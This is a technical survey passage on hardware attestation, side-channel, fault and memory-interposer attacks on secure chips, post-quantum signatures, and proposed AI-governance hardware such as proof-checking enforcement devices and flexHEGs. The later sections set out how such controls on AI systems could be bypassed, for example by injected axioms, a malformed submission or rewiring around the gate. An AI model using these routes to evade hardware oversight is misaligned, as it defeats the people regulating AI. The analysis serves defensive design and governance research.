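The theorem does not apply to Adams Bridge, Caliptra's hardware for ML-DSA, because this hardware masks only one layer of a long calculation and relies on shuffling the order of operations in the other layers. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh's *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* presents a power-analysis attack on Adams Bridge. Iskander and Kirah's *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) finds that the shuffling allows only 64 orders per layer.

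The same paper also shows that a simulated leakage test can pass because its inputs are wrong. The paper's first two versions reported that the masked part of Adams Bridge had passed such a test, but it failed after Iskander and Kirah corrected the inputs. The test also covered an unmasked stage, so the failure does not show that the masking leaks. They did not recover a key.

*Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) reports that full protection through masking makes Caliptra's ML-DSA hardware about six times larger, and proposes a smaller circuit for one of its operations. OpenTitan's developers have chosen a hardware extension that, according to lowRISC, reduces the slowdown from such protection to less than 30%.

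An attacker can also cause errors with a laser or a brief drop in voltage. OpenTitan's boot code therefore repeats important checks and represents true and false as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. These numbers differ in eight bits, so a single flipped bit cannot turn false into true.

VRASED's proof does not account for injected faults. Its monitor signals violations over a single reset wire, and the NuSMV model has no event in which that wire briefly carries the wrong value. Designers could add such faults to the model, for example by letting any bit flip once during a run, and check the rules again. They would still need experiments to learn which bits a laser can flip in a real chip, and whether it can flip several at once. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* announces tests of this kind on OpenTitan,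 along with side-channel measurements.

### Physical access and TEE Anchor

OpenTitan, Caliptra and OpenPRoT include physical attacks in their threat models, whereas VRASED and the main server processors exclude them. Recent attacks on servers show that this exclusion matters. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed the size that a memory module reports, so that two addresses referred to the same memory cell. The parts cost about $10, and one demonstration replays an AMD attestation report.

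Intel and AMD issued fixes, but researchers from the same team then built Battering RAM, a circuit board that fits between the processor and the memory. KU Leuven says the board costs less than 50 euros and that maintenance staff could install it. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their threat models. They said the same a month later about TEE.fail, an attack on servers with newer memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier statement unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation.

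These attacks do not contradict a proof that excludes physical access. They do mean that an appraiser needs some other reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the machine. Sakurai's TEE Anchor offers an organization's word for it:

1. An organization that guards its servers reads the unique identifier of each processor from data that the manufacturer has signed.
2. It issues a certificate for each identifier and publishes it.
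3. The appraiser checks the attestation report as usual, then looks for a certificate from the organization with the same identifier.

An attacker who extracts the attestation key from a server at home can forge reports, but the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the home server's processor, for which the organization has issued no certificate. Checking for the organization's certificate takes about five extra milliseconds. If the organization sells a server or suspects tampering, it can revoke its certificate for that server without waiting for the manufacturer.

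The certificate shows who registered the processor, not where it is today or whether anyone has opened the case. Sakurai treats the organization's security and tampering before delivery as out of scope. TEE Anchor also depends on the manufacturer's honesty. The attestation key in its certificates is only a placeholder, and the appraiser compares only the processor's identifier. A manufacturer could therefore defeat the scheme by certifying an attacker's key under a registered identifier.

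Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but each works only with that company's processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, keeps a shared register of where machines are and may send members to visit a machine. Sakurai considers this costly, but an outsider's visit is better evidence than a certificate from the organization that holds the machine, since the certificate proves nothing if that organization is the suspected attacker.

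### Cryptography as an assumption

Attestation schemes differ in the cryptography they assume is secure. VRASED uses a keyed hash, and its evidence is trustworthy as long as HMAC with SHA-256 is secure. TPM quotes and server processors' reports depend on a signature scheme, a hash function that gives different programs different measurements, and the manufacturer's signatures. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signatures could endorse any number of nonexistent devices, whereas one who steals a single attestation key can imitate only one device. A keyed-hash device may still need signatures for other purposes, such as checking software updates.

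Quantum computers threaten signatures more than hashes. For finding data with a given hash, D'Onghia and Lioy explain, a large one would halve the security level, from 256 bits to 128 in the case of SHA-256. They recommend longer hashes for measured boot, such as SHA-384 or SHA-512, and compare five replacements for today's signatures:

| Scheme | Signature size in bytes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
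| ML-DSA | 2,420–4,627 | Needs careful protection against side channels |
| FN-DSA | 666–1,280 | Needs hardware for floating-point arithmetic |
| SLH-DSA | 7,856–49,856 | Slow to sign |
| XMSS and LMS | 2,500–12,000 | The signer must never use the same part of the key twice |

ML-DSA and FN-DSA rely on lattice problems, which cryptographers have studied less than the hash functions behind the other three schemes. D'Onghia and Lioy therefore prefer hash-based signatures for secure boot. Slow signing does little harm because the manufacturer signs each program only once, and the manufacturer can track which parts of an XMSS or LMS key it has used.

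Attestation reverses these roles, because the device itself must sign a new quote for every challenge. With SLH-DSA, the appraiser might have to wait for the signature. With XMSS or LMS, the device would have to keep a record of which parts of its key it had used, and an attacker who restored an old copy of that record could make the device reuse a part. D'Onghia and Lioy want signing for attestation to be fast, and cite a comparison in which FN-DSA performed best.

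Verifying a signature at boot requires only a public key, so a side channel has no secret to reveal, but signing a quote requires a private key in the device. OpenTitan's production chips already use SLH-DSA to check software at boot, but this does not make their attestation resistant to quantum computers. For Caliptra 2.0, the CHIPS Alliance specification adds Adams Bridge, which can sign with ML-DSA. Trusting a quote signed this way depends on a newer mathematical assumption in place of the older one, and also on Adams Bridge's resistance to power analysis.

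Formal verification can show that the new algorithms' code is correct. Apple, for example, has published its ML-DSA code with proofs that it follows the standard. Such proofs would still hold if someone found a way to forge ML-DSA signatures, because they cover the code and not the difficulty of the underlying problem. If that happened, a manufacturer could replace the algorithm in firmware, but not in a ROM that accepts only one kind of signature.

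## What verified attestation would show about a proof-checking device

VRASED and APEX were designed for sensors and meters, and attested TLS was designed for cloud servers. Several AI safety proposals would use similar hardware to limit what an AI system can do, and they rely on attestation to different degrees.

### What the proposals ask of attestation

An AI system might send a DNA synthesizer a sequence that no human has studied. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that the synthesizer make it only if the request includes a formal proof of safety. They call this kind of enforcement device a provable contract. It is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it permits a physical action. They want similar checks in drones and in the chips that run AI. An AI may write the proofs but not the proof checker, so nobody needs to trust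 the AI, because even a very capable one cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting the checker with sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's keys, and with a network in which devices warn each other of attacks. They would also require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to include such checks. To enforce this, a regulator would need to check whether a device in use still runs the approved checker, which attestation could show.

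Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of designs with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a "verifier" (unrelated to the Verifier in the IETF's architecture) that produces a proof. At the hardware level, they want processors with a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering, which is close to the purpose of attestation. They also expect proofs to help states that distrust each other reach agreements. But a proof is about a design, so a state would still need attestation or an inspection to learn whether a rival's data center runs that design.

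Attestation is central to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". This processor monitors what enters and leaves the chip and signs claims about it, such as how much computation went into training a model. It can optionally block work that breaks a rule.

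In Dalrymple's original concept, the device would enforce agreed rules automatically and never report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not work this way, partly because nobody could justify so much trust in an untried device. They therefore give more weight to signed claims and expect early devices to also need occasional physical inspections.

A guarantee processor would normally check measurements of a chip's work, not a formal proof. It could run a proof checker, though, and the regulator would then face the same questions as with any other enforcement device.

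In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the feasibility of 20 mechanisms. Attestation strong enough for governance, flexHEG claims and hardware off-switches were all rated technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

### Seven claims in one

The statement "this device enforces the rule" combines seven claims, and the theorems about attestation cover only some of them.

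| Claim | Theorem that covers it | Main assumption or gap |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine device answered | Agreement, in symbolic analysis; VRASED's security game | The key has not leaked, and the manufacturer endorses only genuine devices |
| The answer is fresh | Freshness, in symbolic analysis; VRASED's security game | The regulator's software really compares the nonces |
| Memory holds the approved binary | VRASED's soundness; RATA for the period before the measurement | The axioms about the processor and compiler hold, and nobody has tampered with the chip |
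| The binary is a sound proof checker | None about attestation | Needs a separate proof about the checker |
| The checker ran on this submission, and nobody altered its verdict | APEX | The output identifies the submission; VRASED's assumptions hold |
| The verdict controls the action, with no bypass | None of these | Needs a proof about the gate and protection against rewiring |
| The rule captures the intended safety property | None | Depends on human judgment and evidence about the world |

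If the device reports over an encrypted connection, the regulator must also rule out diversion and relay attacks. Otherwise, the evidence may describe a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection.

The entry for APEX has a condition that is easy to miss. APEX's report does not cover the program's input. Suppose the checker outputs only "accept". The owner could run it on a harmless request, obtain a valid proof of execution, and present the verdict as approval of a dangerous one. To prevent this, the checker should output

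(Hash(action), Hash(rule), verdict)

The regulator can then see which action the checker examined and which rule it applied. APEX's ban on interrupts and DMA keeps the submission from changing during the check.

APEX's report informs the regulator but does not open or close anything. If the equipment waits for the regulator's approval, the regulator has to be online for every action. Otherwise the device needs a gate of its own, with a rule such as

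**G** { release → EXEC ∧ (verdict = accept) }

NuSMV could check that a circuit obeys this rule, much as it checked APEX's other rules. But the rule is too weak, because EXEC shows only that some program ran from start to finish. Malware can choose that program, so an imitation checker could open the gate. The device would also have to ensure that only the real checker can open it, for example by keeping the checker in ROM or by using CASU to prevent unauthorized changes to it. VRASED, RATA, APEX and CASU have no such gate, so the gate would need new hardware and a new proof.

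Even a perfect enforcement device fails if the owner can bypass it. An owner could keep the device running to answer the regulator's attestation requests while connecting the synthesizer directly to a laptop, and every theorem in the table would still hold. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar problem with military drones, where it is very hard to ensure that nobody swaps out the attested chip during a conflict.

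Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that evidence from an enclave can show which software ran, but does not stop a developer from running other software without checks. They therefore propose an "interlock", which puts the guarantee processor on the path that all data must take to and from the AI chip. In a synthesizer, the equivalent would be a motor controller that accepts only commands signed by the enforcement device. To bypass the device, the owner would then have to replace the controller, which is harder than moving a cable but not impossible.

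No theorem can show that the rule is the right one. If the rule forbids any sequence that matches a list of known pathogens, a proof can establish that a request matches nothing on the list, but not that the list is complete. The device also cannot detect some distinctions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, which may look the same whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

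### From a hash to a sound checker

Attestation can show the regulator that the device holds the program with the fingerprint c41e, but someone still has to establish that this program accepts only valid proofs.

The task is manageable because a proof checker can be very small. Even if a proof is extremely hard to find, checking it only requires confirming that each step follows a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath system. It can check any proof in standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise argue that people need to understand only the checker, not the AI's design or its proof.

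The line count leaves out the software that runs the checker. Python programs need an interpreter, which is far longer than 300 lines, and a bug in it could make the checker accept a proof it should reject. If the device used Python, the measurement and the soundness argument would both have to cover the interpreter. A checker compiled to machine code doesn't need an interpreter, but it depends on the compiler.

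A correct checker can also give a misleading answer if the submitter controls its axioms. A Metamath file may declare new axioms as well as proofs. An owner submitting such a file could add the axiom "request 17 is safe" and prove it in one step, and the checker would accept the proof. The device itself must therefore fix the axioms and the rule, and accept nothing from outside except proofs.

An attacker may write the submission, so the checker has to handle malformed input. If a long line overflowed a buffer, the submission might make the checker write "accept" without checking anything. The fingerprint would still be c41e, and APEX's flag could stay at 1. A soundness proof has to cover every input to the machine code, including input that is not a proof.

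Four links connect the fingerprint to a sound checker:

1. A machine-checked theorem shows that the checker's source code accepts only valid proofs.
2. A verified compiler, or a proof about the machine code itself, shows that the binary behaves as the source code does.
3. A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source with the same tools and get exactly the same bytes, with the fingerprint c41e.
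4. Attestation shows that the device's memory has that fingerprint.

Reproducible builds and verified compilers solve different problems. If the regulator builds the source and gets the fingerprint c41e, the certifying body did not add anything to the binary. But if the compiler has a bug, every build contains the same error and the fingerprints still match. A verified compiler rules out that bug, but verifying the compiler does not show that the certifying body used it. A matching fingerprint also identifies the program only if nobody can find a second program with the same hash.

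On an MSP430, the compiler would be the weakest of these links, because De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues had to assume it was correct. The verified compiler CompCert supports several larger processor families, including Arm and RISC-V.

Every update breaks the link between the device's attested fingerprint and the soundness proof, because the new binary has a new fingerprint and the old theorem is about the old code. Tegmark and Omohundro propose controlling updates with "meta-contracts", which might require a vote before anyone changes a rule. A vote can authorize an update, but the certifying body would still have to prove the new checker sound.

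### How long a larger checker would take

VRASED takes 0.45 seconds to attest 4 KB at 8 MHz. A checker with its libraries and axioms might occupy 1 MB, which is 256 times as much. At the same rate, attesting it would take

256 × 0.45 seconds ≈ 115 seconds

The calculation only illustrates the scale, because such a program would not fit in an MSP430's memory.

With VRASED alone, the regulator might accept this delay once a day, although the device could do nothing else for almost two minutes. With APEX, the device would have to measure the whole checker again after every run to prove that the checker ran. That might be acceptable for a DNA synthesizer, whose jobs take hours, but not for a robot arm.

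A designer could shorten the wait by using a smaller checker, since measuring 16 KB would take 1.8 seconds, or with RATA's shortcut, which would avoid most full measurements but which no theorem covers. Faster hardware helps most. HYDRA's board would measure 1 MB in a fraction of a second, but most of HYDRA's code is unverified. Extending VRASED's proof to a faster processor is therefore a bigger obstacle than speed.

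### What a larger processor would change

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues think their model also fits other chips in the MSP430's class, such as Atmel's ATmega. They say that moving VRASED to a different processor would require a designer to state new axioms for it and then adapt the temporal rules and the monitor. For a processor with several cores, caches and a pipeline, these changes would affect most of the argument.

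| Part of VRASED's argument | On a larger processor |
|---|---|
| The program counter holds the address of the current instruction | A pipeline works on several instructions at once, and each core has its own counter |
| One address signal shows every access by the processor | A cache can supply data without any access to main memory, and several cores may access memory at once |
| One pair of signals shows every DMA access | Many devices may have their own DMA controllers |
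| A reset clears the registers | Caches and other internal storage may also hold traces of the key |
| Nothing else runs during attestation | Another core could change the measured memory |
| The compiler preserves meaning | A verified compiler may be available |
| The source code computes HMAC correctly | The proof carries over |
| Forging evidence requires forging HMAC | The reduction carries over once designers have again proved that the key stays secret and the measurement is sound |

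The definition of soundness would also need rewriting because it assumes a single program counter. It refers to the moment when the program counter reaches the attestation code, but a chip with four cores has four program counters.

A manufacturer could put the proof checker on a small, simple chip and run the AI on a separate processor. Petrie and Aarne favor a separate guarantee processor partly because outsiders can audit a small chip more easily than an AI accelerator. However, they would like it to recheck some of the accelerator's work, which they estimate would take about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell, a recent Nvidia AI chip. That is far more than a microcontroller can supply. Checking formal proofs takes much less computing power, so a device that only checks proofs could be closer in size to the chips that VRASED's theorem covers.

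### Whether formal guarantees reach physical systems

Machine-checked proofs used to require years of expert labor. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort behind seL4 gargantuan, and their plan depended on AI that could write such proofs quickly. Omohundro's reply to Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast came true, and AI agents now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics.

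Proofs that are easier to produce strengthen the case for enforcement devices when the claim is about a design. It may now be practical to prove that a larger processor satisfies its axioms, that a compiler preserves meaning, or that a gate opens only for an approved checker. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, but people still have to read the theorem and decide whether it states the property they need. For example, Zain and colleagues' zero-advantage theorem is not evidence that their protocol resists forgery.

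Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only provable safety is good enough. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a capable adversary may find that sequence. This argument applies to a mathematical description of the computer. A proof rules out every attack that the description covers, and the description covers attacks with a laser only if someone has included them.

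Dickson makes this objection about the physical world in general. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit in the computer or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it. Dickson concludes that formal methods will not soon give strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and at best will give guarantees about rough approximations.

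Every theorem about devices in the table of claims assumes that the chip works as designed, so the point about the short circuit applies to all of them. This limits what the regulator can conclude, but the theorems are still useful. A proof that malware cannot read the key rules out one kind of attack, which lets the regulator concentrate on physical attacks.

Dickson's other main objection is to the rule, because a device would need to simulate a human body for years to predict whether a DNA sequence could harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on the essay replied that the proposals are narrower than this. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, hardware that works only in certain places, and machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A device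 only has to compare strings of letters to enforce a list of forbidden sequences.

Each side is right about part of the literature. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would show, for any given sequence, that the risk of harm is below a set bound, and Tegmark and Omohundro describe designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson's objection applies fully to these goals.

Omohundro answers that engineers should design systems so that their safety is provable, instead of trying to prove things about systems built without that aim. Engineering fields already have formal models and design rules, and AI can help translate them into proof assistants. Another participant in the same discussion accepts this for a program's own behavior. A proof could show, for instance, that software never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But no one knows how to specify that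 a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet, because the specification would have to list every way the rest of the world can go wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because developers must then show that the model matches reality instead of showing that the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time listing specific threats, but supports verified software as one part of a wider effort. Dalrymple and colleagues' partial reply is to monitor the system while it runs and switch it off if the world model's predictions fail. They add that switching off is not always safe. A self-driving car, for example, needs a trustworthy backup.

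In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behavior faces fundamental limits, and reports a proof that even simplified versions of one verification problem are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, but anyone can check a "yes" answer quickly given the right certificate. A proof-checking device leaves the search for proofs to the submitter, so the result affects the submitter more than the device, but writing the rule is still difficult.

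Other doubts concern the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 analysis of ways to monitor large-scale AI development, warns that outside security experts appear never to have tested most AI chips by attacking them, and that robust security features are inherently difficult to build into such fast hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper on restricting access to AI models, supports flexHEGs but notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace the others at the frontier of AI development.

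Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip can resist every attack. That standard suits a treaty, under which the other parties can respond once they discover a violation. Petrie and Aarne agree that revealing tampering is enough for claims about past use, but for promises about future use they want an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets past its checks. An enforcement device has to prevent future misuse, so it needs the stronger protection. Otherwise its owner could open the case and make a pathogen before an inspector finds the broken seal.
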